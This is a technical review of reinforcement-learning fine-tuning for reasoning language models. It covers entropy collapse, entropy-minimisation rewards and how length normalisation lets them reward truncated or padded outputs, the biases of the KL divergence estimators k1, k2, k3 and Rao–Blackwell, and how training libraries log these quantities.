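Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They tracked policy entropy, the average per-token entropy of the model being trained (the "policy") on the training problems. In every run, entropy dropped steeply at the start and then sank towards zero, a pattern called entropy collapse. Meanwhile, accuracy rose quickly and levelled off. The first 200 of 2,400 update steps accounted for 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing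 Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, observed the same collapse in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose entropy started at about 0.25, fell sharply within 50 steps and soon approached zero.

Reinforcement tends to lower entropy because most of it goes to tokens that were already likely. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, so that the entropy is 0.325 nats. An update that raises the likely token to 0.95 lowers entropy to 0.199, while one that raises the unlikely token to 0.2 increases it to 0.500. The likely token is reinforced more often because the model samples it nine times as often, and a reasonably competent model is more often right when it is confident.

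Cui and colleagues derive a formula in which the drop in entropy after a small update is roughly proportional to the covariance between an action's log-probability and its advantage, with the advantage weighted by the action's probability in ordinary policy-gradient training. To test the formula, they treated each whole response as one action. The formula then strictly applies to sequence entropy and uses the response's total log-probability, but they divided the log-probability by length and compared the result with entropy per token. The two curves still had similar shapes during training.

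Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, found that the covariance estimate barely predicted actual entropy changes, with a correlation of at most 0.05 on three models. Their own estimate, which also accounts for the entropy at each position, reached about 0.4. The two findings can both be right, because two curves that start high and flatten out will look alike even if one predicts little about individual changes in the other.

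### The performance–entropy law

Cui and colleagues also fitted a simple equation to accuracy on test problems, $R$, and policy entropy, $H$:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. When the entropy $H$ reaches 0, accuracy reaches its ceiling of $b - a$. Since $H$ is an average within each response, $e^{H}$ is essentially the Branching Factor, so in the equation, accuracy rises linearly as the effective number of next tokens falls towards 1.

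The equation closely fitted more than 200 data points with only two coefficients per curve. The coefficients were nearly the same for three training algorithms, and within the Qwen2.5 family they varied smoothly with model size. Cui and colleagues fitted the equation to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and used it to forecast the next 200 steps. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points on mathematics and 1.2 on code.

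At the low entropies of these runs, the equation is nearly linear in entropy. For example, if accuracy is 20% at an entropy of 0.25 and 35% at 0.10, the equation predicts a ceiling of 43.8% at zero entropy, and a straight line predicts 45%. A close fit is therefore not very surprising, because entropy and accuracy both change most in the same early part of training. The forecasts are better evidence, because they show that the early relationship between entropy lost and accuracy gained persists in an ordinary run. They do not show that accuracy can rise only if entropy falls.

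Cui and colleagues say the law describes runs without any intervention to keep entropy up, and they warn that it may not be universal, since other researchers had seen different patterns. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its level at the start of training. Accuracy kept rising, and the model ended with an average accuracy of 45.4% on five mathematics benchmarks and an entropy of 0.309, compared with 45.0% and 0.018 for ordinary GRPO. This is strong evidence against the idea that a model must lose entropy to gain accuracy, though it doesn't refute the law as a description of ordinary runs.

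The team's comparison of 19 runs with different training methods and settings, all on the full set of training problems, makes the point more strongly. Ten of these runs ended with entropy above 0.1, and their accuracy on the five benchmarks averaged 44.2%. Five ended below 0.025, and theirs averaged 44.3%. The difference appears when a model gets 64 attempts at each problem and needs only one correct answer. On that measure the high-entropy runs averaged 73.6% and the low-entropy runs 70.2%. Entropy therefore seems to be a better guide to the range of solutions a model can still find than to its accuracy on a single attempt. (The comparison is rough, because the accuracies come from each run's best checkpoint and the entropies from its last step.)

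The relationship also depends on the task. For the same team's model, trained only on mathematics, the rank correlation between entropy and single-attempt accuracy ranged from −0.89 on code to 0.63 on following instructions. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model solved 71.0% of MATH500, compared with 77.2% for the best method. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of many training runs, describes some runs in which low entropy was a sign of productive sharpening and one in which entropy stayed high while accuracy repeatedly rose and fell. It recommends reading entropy together with validation scores.

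### Two definitions of policy entropy

Papers differ in how they average the policy entropy they plot. Cui et al. and Xu et al. average it within each response. Hao et al. take a pooled average over each prompt's group of responses, then average the results over prompts. Xu et al. adopt Hao et al.'s formula for entropy change but still average entropy within each response.

The choice matters whenever response lengths change. For example, a model might give short and long responses to a prompt equally often. The short responses have 100 tokens, each with an entropy of 0.5 nats. The long ones would have 900 tokens with 0.1 nats each, but the developer cuts generation off at 300. The developer then raises the limit to 900 without updating the model, so its next-token distribution after any given text stays the same.

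| Nats | Response total | Per-response average | Pooled average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 300 tokens | 40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Limit of 900 tokens | 70 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Same limit, four in five responses long | 82 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

The pooled average falls by 30%, which looks like the start of a collapse, but the per-response average does not change and the total rises by 75%. In the bottom row, training has changed only the opening token, which decides between a short and a long response. (The table omits that token's own entropy, which is under 0.7 nats.) Here the per-response average falls by 40% and the pooled average by 21%, so neither average is always more sensitive. Fitting the performance–entropy law to the pooled curve would also give different coefficients and a different ceiling.

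Responses do reach the token limit in real training. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* describes a 7-billion-parameter run with Clip-Cov, a remedy from Cui and colleagues that skips the update for a few of the tokens with high covariance. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, responses filled the token limit and accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2%. The share of responses that gave a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Most updates around that time carried no learning signal, because nearly every response failed and the advantages were therefore zero. A plot of response length would have made the problem obvious, regardless of the entropy curve.

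### Causes of the collapse, and overconfidence

*Revisiting Entropy* traces entropy collapse to three features of the training set-up. One is clipping, which limits how much GRPO can change each token's probability over the several updates it often makes from one batch of responses. GRPO stops raising the probability of a token in a good response once it reaches 1.2 times what it was when the model wrote the batch, and stops lowering the probability of a token in a bad response once it falls to 0.8 times what it was.

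The upper limit can't affect a token with a probability of 0.9, because 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012. The upper limit therefore mainly limits the growth of rare tokens in correct responses, which would raise entropy. When Jin and colleagues raised the limit to 1.28, the run ended with an entropy of 0.54 instead of 0.018. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that clipping has this effect even if the rewards are random. Entropy can therefore fall because of the algorithm's settings, even if the model has learned nothing.

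More updates per batch also make entropy collapse faster under the usual limits. Raising the number from one to four lowered final entropy from 0.118 to 0.018. Average accuracy rose by less than a point, while the share of problems solved in 64 attempts fell from 74.4% to 71.3%. The remaining factor is the variety of the training problems. With 616 problems instead of about 17,000, entropy ended below 0.03, but one of the two small sets gave slightly higher accuracy than the full set.

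Jin and colleagues also separated the updates by the sign of the advantage. Entropy ended at 0.015 in a run trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, and at 0.88 in a run trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantages. This fits the two-token example, since rewarding likely tokens concentrates probability and penalising them spreads it out. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 42.3% and 42.7%.

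The same team argues that entropy collapse makes models overconfident. They compared the average log-probability per token of correct and incorrect responses. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave correct responses higher probabilities than incorrect ones. After GRPO, it gave both kinds higher probabilities than before, and the gap between them was narrower. Rewarding low entropy strengthened this effect, and rewarding high entropy weakened it.

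The models clearly became more confident in wrong responses, but the narrower gap is weaker evidence than it seems. Log-probabilities cannot rise above zero, so the gap has to shrink as both averages approach zero. If the averages for correct and incorrect responses go from −0.20 and −0.30 to −0.010 and −0.015, the gap falls from 0.10 to 0.005, although the correct responses may be just as easy to pick out. These are also per-token averages, so a change in the relative lengths of correct and incorrect responses could move them. A rank-based measure would avoid the problem of scale but not the problem of length.

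### Certainty as a reward

If models are more often right when they are confident, rewarding confidence might improve them without an answer key. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits them with the first study of it in the post-training of language models. They fine-tuned models to lower token entropy on their own unlabelled outputs, used negative entropy as the only reward in reinforcement learning, and, in a third method that needed no training, adjusted next-token scores during generation. With the reinforcement learning method, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model matched or outperformed the same model trained with GRPO and another standard method on 60,000 labelled examples.

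An entropy reward can use either the log-probability of the response the model wrote (sequence-level) or the negative entropy of the whole next-token distribution at each position (token-level). When summed over a response and averaged over many samples, both equal minus the sequence entropy, but they differ on a single response. At a position with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the token-level reward falls by 0.325 nats whichever token the model samples, so it favours one token over the other only through the entropy of the text that follows. The sequence-level reward falls by 0.105 nats for the likely token and 2.303 for the unlikely one, which directly reinforces the likely token.

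*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different team from *Revisiting Entropy*, compares both versions with two other certainty rewards. All four are divided by the number of tokens in the response. This division turns the sequence-level reward into average log-likelihood, the score that ranked a fluent mistake above a correct answer in the multiplication example. The other two rewards are self-certainty, which measures how far each next-token distribution is from uniform, and probability disparity, which is the average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens.

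The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and the training data was 6,753 programming problems. For each problem, the model wrote 16 responses of up to 8,192 tokens each. The comparison was a GRPO run with real tests.

Accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, rose at first under the certainty rewards. It peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps with the token-level reward and at 15.1% after 50 steps with the sequence-level reward, while GRPO reached 15.4% at step 100. Accuracy under the certainty rewards then levelled off or declined, falling to 9.3% by step 200 with self-certainty.

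Meanwhile, response length under all four certainty rewards fell from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, compared with about 5,300 under GRPO. Words typical of reasoning became less than half as common, and repetition increased. Average surprisal per token fell from 1.05 nats to between 0.10 and 0.21. Multiplying by the average lengths suggests that total surprisal per response fell by roughly 97% to 99%, so the per-token figures understate the drop in uncertainty.

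Other results from the same study went the opposite way. In five configurations, responses grew almost to the limit and became nearly deterministic.

| Reward | Passes over each batch | Final length (tokens) | Average surprisal (nats) | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level entropy | 1 | about 8,100 | near 0 | 16.6% | 13.9% |
| Sequence-level entropy | 1 | about 8,000 | 0.006 | 15.1% | 13.9% |
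| Probability disparity | 1 | about 8,180 | 0.005 | 15.0% | 13.3% |
| Token-level entropy | 3 | about 8,174 | 0.007 | 15.8% | 8.3% |
| Probability disparity | 3 | about 8,150 | 0.014 | 15.3% | 14.2% |

The one-pass configurations use the same default settings as the runs whose responses had shrunk to about a thousand tokens by step 100. Their final figures come from steps 150 to 170. Jin and colleagues do not explain the difference in length. The responses may have shrunk and then grown again, or repeated runs with the same settings may have ended differently.

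### Why dividing by length didn't help

Without division, an entropy reward is a total, so it gives the model an incentive to write less, just as total likelihood favours short answers. Dividing by length seems to remove this incentive, because a long response no longer loses reward just for having more tokens. It does so only if every token has the same entropy. Suppose a response has $T$ tokens with an average entropy of $m$, and the model adds one more with entropy $h$. The new average is

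$$m + \frac{h - m}{T + 1}$$

Adding a token with below-average entropy lowers the average, and so does removing one with above-average entropy. The model can therefore raise its reward by adding predictable steps or leaving out uncertain ones.

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that most tokens in a model's reasoning have low entropy and a small fraction have high entropy. It calls the high-entropy ones forking tokens, since the reasoning can take different paths from them. Suppose a full solution has 900 tokens at 0.05 nats and 100 forking tokens at 1.5 nats. The model could lower its total entropy by writing only 100 tokens, five of them forking tokens. It could also lower its mean entropy per token by keeping the full solution and repeating the last line for another 7,000 tokens at 0.001 nats each.

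| Response | Tokens | Total entropy (nats) | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full working | 1,000 | 195 | 0.195 |
| Hardly any working | 100 | 12 | 0.123 |
| Full working, then repetition | 8,000 | 202 | 0.025 |

A reward based on the total would rank the response with hardly any working first and the repetitive one last. A reward based on the average would rank the repetitive response first by a wide margin, and the response with hardly any working would still rank above the one with full working. Dividing by length therefore still rewards the model for cutting its reasoning, and also rewards it for padding.

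Padding could also explain why the models that filled the length limit still solved some problems, since the tests can pass if the program comes before the repetition. With one pass per batch, accuracy was 13.3% to 13.9% for the three rewards that led to full-length outputs. With 12 responses per problem instead of 16, the same rewards led to short outputs and accuracies of 12.5% to 12.9%.

The reason a given run goes one way or the other is less clear. Training can only reinforce responses the model happens to write, so early chance differences may matter. Jin and colleagues suggest that the strength of the learning signal matters too. Lower and higher sampling temperatures both led to short outputs. A small penalty for KL divergence from the starting model prevented the full-length outputs, but those runs still ended with responses of about 1,000 to 1,200 tokens. The penalty improved accuracy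 slightly with some rewards but not with others.

Certainty also became a worse guide to correctness, because rewarding it raised the model's confidence in correct and incorrect programs alike. Jin and colleagues measured how well certainty ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones, and found that it did so less well after training on certainty than after GRPO. Because this measure uses only ranks, it avoids the shrinking scale that weakens the similar finding in *Revisiting Entropy*.

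The early gains are still real, and they agree with what Agarwal and colleagues found. Stopping in time may preserve them. When Jin and colleagues switched from self-certainty to GRPO at step 50, the model reached 15.1%, about the same as with GRPO from the start. When they switched at step 105, it reached only 12.0% in the 40 steps they allowed. After training with the token-level reward, however, switching late had almost no effect on the final score.

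In a version of the experiment with a 16,384-token limit, random rewards gave 15.2% on LiveCodeBench, while the best certainty reward gave 14.5%. This suggests that the certainty signal added little for this model, although random rewards are not quite a neutral baseline, because clipping alone can change entropy under them.

Qwen3-4B, a stronger model, did much better. With self-certainty as the reward, it reached 41.5% on the same benchmark, compared with 34.6% under GRPO, and self-certainty stayed ahead to the end of the 105-step run. On a newer set of problems from the benchmark, the two scored about the same, with 26.3% for self-certainty and 26.5% for GRPO. Responses also stayed longer under self-certainty and the token-level reward than under the other two certainty rewards, which did worse.

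## Estimating KL divergence from samples: a sentiment-tuned GPT-2

Researchers have to estimate KL divergence from sampled responses, so a published figure depends on the estimator as well as on the averaging. Amini and colleagues compared several estimators on GPT-2, a small 2019 language model they had fine-tuned to write positive film reviews.

Computing the exact sum over all possible responses is infeasible even for a model this small. GPT-2 picks each token from a vocabulary of 50,257, so there are about $10^{470}$ possible texts of exactly 100 tokens. Efficient exact methods are known for a few very simple models, such as deterministic finite-state automata, which generate text by moving between a fixed number of states, but not for neural language models.

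### Three estimators: k1, k2 and k3

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three ways of turning the two probabilities of a sampled response into an estimate, and most training software still uses them. As before, $p$ is the fine-tuned model and $q$ the reference. Write $r = q(y \mid x)/p(y \mid x)$ for the ratio of the reference's probability to the fine-tuned model's. Then

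$$k_1 = -\ln r \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln r)^2 \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \ln r$$

The plain estimate, $k_1$, is just the log-ratio. For the two responses A and B of the toy case, $r$ is 5 and 0.556.

| | Response A (probability 0.1) | Response B (probability 0.9) | Expected value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | −1.609 | 0.588 | 0.368 | 0.659 |
| $k_2$ | 1.295 | 0.173 | 0.285 | 0.337 |
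| $k_3$ | 2.391 | 0.143 | 0.368 | 0.674 |

The true KL divergence is 0.368, so $k_1$ and $k_3$ are unbiased and $k_2$ is 23% too low. Only $k_1$ can be negative. $k_2$ is a square, and $k_3$ can't fall below zero because $\ln r$ is never more than $r - 1$.

$k_3$ is $k_1$ plus a control variate, a quantity that has a known average and tends to vary in the opposite direction from the noise in $k_1$. Here the control variate is $r - 1$, which is 4 for A and −0.444 for B. Weighted by the fine-tuned model's probabilities, these values average to zero, so adding $r - 1$ leaves the expected value unchanged.

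Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions with equal spread and slightly different means. When the true KL divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for $k_1$ and 1.4 times for $k_2$ and $k_3$, and the bias of $k_2$ was 0.2%. When the true KL divergence was 0.5, the standard deviation was 2 times the true value for $k_1$ and 1.7 times for $k_3$, and the bias of $k_2$ was 25%. Schulman concluded that $k_3$ appeared to be "a strictly better estimator" than $k_2$.

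$k_3$ is less noisy than $k_1$ only when the models are close together. For these normal distributions, with a KL divergence of $K$, the variance of $k_1$ is $2K$ and that of $k_3$ is $e^{2K} - 1 - 2K$, so $k_3$ is less noisy only while $K$ is below about 0.63 nats. In the toy case, whose distributions aren't normal, $k_1$ is already slightly less noisy at 0.368 nats. For the tuned GPT-2, the KL divergence was 6.76 nats per response. Two normal distributions that far apart would give $k_1$ a standard deviation of 3.7 nats and $k_3$ one of about 860.

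### The film-review test

The reference model in the GPT-2 experiment had already been trained on a collection of IMDB film reviews and wrote both positive and negative ones. Amini and colleagues then applied direct preference optimisation with 5,000 examples from the same collection. For each prompt they sampled four reviews and formed all six pairs, and a sentiment classifier marked the more positive review in each pair as preferred.

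To test the estimators, they took the first two to eight tokens of 512 other reviews as prompts and sampled 4,000 responses to each from the tuned model. They computed each estimate from 1, 5 or 10 responses per prompt and repeated the calculation until they had used all the responses.

| Estimator | 1 response per prompt | 10 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ($k_1$) | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
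| Horvitz–Thompson | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Control variate, weight 1 ($k_3$) | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Control variate, tuned weight | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Rao–Blackwell | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The figures after the ± are standard deviations, apparently of averages over all 512 prompts. If so, an estimate from a single response to a single prompt has a standard deviation $\sqrt{512}$ times as large, or about 3.6 nats for $k_1$. That is more than half the KL divergence being estimated, so an estimate from one prompt and a handful of responses is of little use.

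$k_3$ did far worse than the plain estimate because of reviews that the tuned model rarely writes. Fine-tuning made negative reviews improbable but not impossible, and the reference model still gives them plenty of probability. If the reference gives a sampled review 1,000 times the probability that the tuned model does, the review's $k_1$ is −6.9 but its $k_3$ is 992, which alone raises an average over 4,000 responses by 0.25 nats. The standard deviation of $k_3$ became extremely large for neutral prompts and for prompts that invited a negative review.

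The average of 6.28 is 0.48 too low, even though $k_3$ is supposed to be unbiased. Amini and colleagues attribute this to numerical instability in computing $r$, but missing samples could also produce it. The average of $r$ over the tuned model's responses equals 1 only if those responses eventually cover everything the reference might write. In the toy case, if fine-tuning had removed A, every sample would be B, with $r = 0.5$. $k_3$ would then always be 0.193, although the KL divergence would be 0.693. The difference of 0.5 is exactly the probability the reference gives to A, which is never sampled. Similarly, the GPT-2 shortfall of 0.48 would be expected if the sampled reviews covered only about half of the reference's probability. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that $k_3$ can have severe bias or infinite variance when the two models'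 rare responses differ.

A smaller weight $\alpha$ on the control variate avoids the damage, making the estimator $k_1 + \alpha(r - 1)$. The weight that minimises the variance is the sum of the reverse and forward KL divergences divided by the variance of $r$. In the toy case this is 0.494, and both responses then give exactly 0.368. For GPT-2, Amini and colleagues estimated the best weight from 1,000 samples and found no visible improvement over the plain estimate, presumably because the variance of $r$ was so large that the best weight was close to zero.

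The Horvitz–Thompson estimator made no difference either. It counts each distinct response once, weighted by its known probability divided by its chance of appearing in the sample. This helps when samples repeat, but long reviews almost never repeat, and without repeats the formula reduces to the plain average.

### Why length matters for k3

The ratio $r$ for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so its standard deviation can grow exponentially with length. Suppose every position has two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 under the fine-tuned model and 0.8 and 0.2 under the reference. The table shows the standard deviation of each estimate from a single response.

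| Tokens | KL divergence (nats) | $k_1$ | $k_3$ of the whole response | $k_3$ of each token, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.037 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 3.67 | 2.43 | 194 | 0.90 |

Computing $k_1$ per token and summing gives the same result as computing it on the whole response, because the token log-ratios add up to the response's log-ratio. For $k_3$, the choice makes a very large difference. The sum of the per-token $k_3$ values is also unbiased, and it is the least noisy of the three estimators at 100 tokens, because the models are close at every position even though they are far apart over the whole response.

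Amini and colleagues applied $k_3$ to whole reviews, while training libraries generally apply it to tokens, so their result is a weaker warning about everyday practice than it seems. The token-level estimate can still jump if the model samples a token to which the reference model assigns a much higher probability, but it doesn't multiply that token's probability ratio by those of all the other tokens.

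### Replacing samples with exact values

The Rao–Blackwell estimator uses information that the other estimators throw away. At every position both models compute probabilities for the entire vocabulary, but $k_1$ uses only those of the token that the model happened to sample. The alternative is to keep the sampled text as context and average the log-ratio over every token that could have come next. For one response, the estimate is

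$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \ln \frac{p(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{q(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The inner sum is the exact KL divergence at that position, so by the chain rule the estimate is unbiased. It can't be negative, since every term is a KL divergence. In the toy case, every response gives exactly 0.368.

With real responses, the estimate still has some noise because the sampled text determines which next-token distributions enter the sum. For GPT-2, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11, which roughly halves the variance, as sampling twice as many reviews would.

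The Rao–Blackwell estimate never has a higher variance than the plain estimate at any single position, but it can over the whole sum, because sampled log-ratios at different positions can cancel. Amini and colleagues state that its variance is never higher. Suppose the tuned model opens a review with "Good" 90% of the time and "Bad" 10% of the time, while the reference uses each half the time. After "Good" the two models agree. After "Bad" the tuned model always continues with one particular word, to which the reference gives a probability of 1/9. The total log-ratio is 0.588 for "Good" and −1.609 + 2.197 = 0.588 for "Bad", so the plain estimate, $k_1$, equals the true KL divergence every time. The Rao–Blackwell estimate is 0.368 after "Good" and 2.565 after "Bad", which gives the right average but a standard deviation of 0.66. The published proof does not hold in such cases because one step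 replaces independent responses, one for each position, with a single response. The method still had the lowest spread across the prompts in the GPT-2 test, so it remains worth using, with a check on its variance.

The extra arithmetic is small, since sampling the response already required the full distributions. Memory can be a bigger obstacle. For a response of 8,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, storing the full distributions takes 1.2 billion probabilities per model, whereas $k_1$ needs 8,000. One reason Schulman gives for using estimators is that it is convenient to store only the sampled tokens' log-probabilities.

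Amini and colleagues also derived a Rao–Blackwell version of the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model, and used it in reinforcement learning on the same film-review task. Over five runs with each method, reward and KL divergence varied much less with the Rao–Blackwell version than with the plain one. They then trained 18 models with each method, at various penalty strengths, and looked for those that no other model beat on both reward and KL divergence. The Rao–Blackwell method produced 76% of these models, and 95% of those with a KL divergence below 5.

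PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, reuses responses from a slightly older version of the model, and common PPO code reweights them to match the current model. Replacing the sampled log-ratios with exact values in this code without further changes gives the wrong average, because the sum over the vocabulary uses the older model's probabilities instead of the current model's.

### How dividing by length makes the estimate negative

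All these figures are response totals. In the toy case, dividing each sampled log-ratio by the length of its response gave an expected value of −0.156, which no KL divergence can have. The formula for the expected per-response average shows what goes wrong:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right] = \sum_y \frac{p(y \mid x)}{T(y)} \ln\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

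Each response should count in proportion to its probability, but here it counts in proportion to its probability divided by its length. A gets a weight of 0.1/1 = 0.1, and B gets 0.9/100 = 0.009. A, the response with the negative log-ratio, therefore has 92% of the weight, although the fine-tuned model produces it only 10% of the time.

The usual proof that KL divergence is never negative depends on the correct weights. Since $\ln r$ is at most $r - 1$, the log-ratio $-\ln r$ is at least $1 - r$. Weighted by $p$, the right-hand side averages to zero, so the expected log-ratio is at least zero. After division by length, the same argument gives only

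$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\frac{1}{T}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{1}{T}\right]$$

The right-hand side is the average of $1/T$ after fine-tuning minus the average before. If fine-tuning makes responses longer, this average usually falls and the bound becomes negative. In the toy case the bound is 0.109 − 0.505 = −0.396, which is below the estimate's expected value of −0.156. If fine-tuning makes responses shorter, the estimate can't be negative in expectation, but it can be much too high. If the fine-tuned model had instead given A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1, the KL divergence would still be 0.368, but dividing by length would raise the expected per-response average to 0.527.

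The expected average can turn negative even when the lengths differ by much less than a hundredfold. If A had 1,000 tokens and the models still differed at only one position, this would happen once B passed about 3,300 tokens. In real responses, the models also differ at positions that have little to do with length. Those differences add a positive amount to the average, so the error may make the estimated KL divergence too small without making it negative.

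The response total and the pooled average keep the correct sign because neither gives a response extra weight for being short. The pooled average needs enough responses in the pool, though. With one response, it equals the per-response average, and its expected value is −0.156. The expected value is −0.013 with two responses and 0.0015 with three. Pooling over very small batches and then averaging the results can therefore reintroduce part of the error.

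Switching to another estimator removes the minus sign but not necessarily the error. These are the expected values for the toy case, with a large pool in the last column:

| Nats | Response total | Per-response average | Pooled average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.368 | −0.156 | 0.0041 |
| $k_2$ | 0.285 | 0.131 | 0.0032 |
| $k_3$ | 0.368 | 0.240 | 0.0041 |
| Exact KL at each position | 0.368 | 0.040 | 0.0041 |

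The per-response average of $k_3$ is six times that of the exact values. $k_3$ is biased too, because the control variate $r - 1$ no longer averages to zero after division by length. This error is harder to notice than the one in $k_1$, because 0.240 is a plausible KL divergence. Using exact values at each position avoids the problem, because it leaves no sampled log-ratio whose sign could depend on the response's length.

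### What training libraries log

Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* for TRL, a widely used fine-tuning library, recommends mean reward and KL divergence as the two main metrics to watch in reinforcement learning. TRL's *GRPO Trainer* page describes the metric "kl" as the average KL divergence from the reference model, "calculated over generated completions". This could mean an average of response totals, a per-response average or a pooled average. The page gives the single-token formula for $k_3$ as its estimator. TRL's older guide to PPO describes "objective/kl" as a mean KL divergence, which is ambiguous in the same way.

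The choice changes the scale of the number. If the tuned GPT-2's reviews averaged 50 tokens, a response total of 6.76 and a pooled average of 0.135 would describe the same model. Multiplying a pooled average by the mean response length, which the GRPO trainer also logs, gives the response total. The same conversion works for a per-response average only if all responses have the same length.

Many GRPO runs don't log a KL estimate. TRL sets the strength of the KL penalty to zero by default, and the trainer logs "kl" only if the penalty is on, so a developer who keeps the default settings has to compute the divergence separately.

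In EasyDeL, another training library, the GRPO code averages $k_3$ over the tokens of each response and then over responses, and logs the result as "mean_kl". This combination gives 0.240 instead of 0.040 in the toy case. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* returns a $k_3$ value for each token, which the user then sums or averages. According to its documentation, the estimate is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the model being compared with the target. On any other text, the result is still non-negative but estimates neither direction of KL divergence.

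The word "kl" can also refer to different estimators. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) lists $k_1$ as the estimator that verl uses when the penalty type is set to "kl". $k_1$ is the estimator whose average within a response can be negative, so the reduction over tokens matters more there than the name suggests. verl's source code also includes an adaptive controller that adjusts the penalty's strength to approach a target KL divergence. A target of 6 would be close to the tuned GPT-2's response total, but an average per token would hardly ever reach it, so a target copied from another project has to be used with that project's way of averaging.

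### A good estimate can be a bad loss

Training software often adds a KL estimate to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and computes the gradient by automatic differentiation. This gradient can be wrong even if the estimate is unbiased, because changing the model changes both the log-ratio of each response and how often the model produces it, and differentiating the estimate captures only the change in the log-ratio. In the toy case, the true derivative of the KL divergence with respect to the raw score behind A's probability is −0.198. On average, differentiating $k_1$ gives zero, $k_2$ gives −0.198 and $k_3$ gives −0.400. Tang and Munos show that the biased estimator $k_2$ has the correct gradient, the unbiased $k_1$ adds only noise, and $k_3$ follows the gradient of the forward KL divergence. They also show that a loss built from separate token estimates ignores the effect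 of each token on later ones, so even $k_2$ gives only part of the gradient for a whole response. Subtracting the estimate from the reward instead gives the correct gradient with $k_1$. Shah and colleagues tested these options by training two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. With $k_1$ in the loss, several runs became unstable, and with $k_3$ in the reward, accuracy partly or completely collapsed at every penalty strength they tried. Training was stable with $k_3$ in the loss, the usual choice in GRPO, but $k_1$ in the reward gave better models. For Qwen2.5-7B at the weakest penalty, its average relative gain over $k_3$ in the loss was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions.

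## Reasoning models scored by the models they were trained from

A KL estimate needs both models' probabilities for the sampled text, but some researchers use only the base model's. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in their much-debated study, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They concluded that reinforcement learning adds no fundamentally new reasoning and only makes a model more likely to use reasoning its base model already had.

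### The perplexity test

The team picked two problems at random from AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. For each problem, they sampled 16 responses from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, and 16 from SimpleRL-Qwen2.5-7B, the same model after reinforcement learning with GRPO. They added eight responses from OpenAI's reasoning model o1 for comparison, then scored all the responses with the base model.

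The perplexities of the trained model's responses closely matched the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses. Yue and colleagues inferred that the base model was highly likely to generate such responses. From this and their other evidence, they concluded that the base model's distribution already contained all the trained model's reasoning paths.

The observation came from only two problems, but it held up when *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) repeated the measurement on whole benchmarks, with 16 responses to every problem. Models increasingly wrote responses with low base-model perplexity as training went on. The inference drawn from this observation is weaker than the observation itself.

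### Low perplexity without a small divergence

The average surprisal of the trained model's responses under the base model equals the trained model's entropy plus its KL divergence from the base model. Reinforcement learning usually lowers entropy, so the average surprisal can fall even as the divergence grows.

Yue and colleagues reported output entropies on AMC23, another set of competition problems, of 0.47 nats per token for the base model and 0.22 for the trained model at the same temperature. The base model's own responses therefore have an average surprisal of about 0.47 nats per token, or a perplexity of 1.60. The table shows what the KL divergence would be if the base model assigned the trained model's responses an average surprisal at or below that level.

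| Average surprisal of trained responses under the base | Perplexity | KL per token (nats) | KL over 1,000 tokens | KL over 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.25 | 250 | 1,250 |
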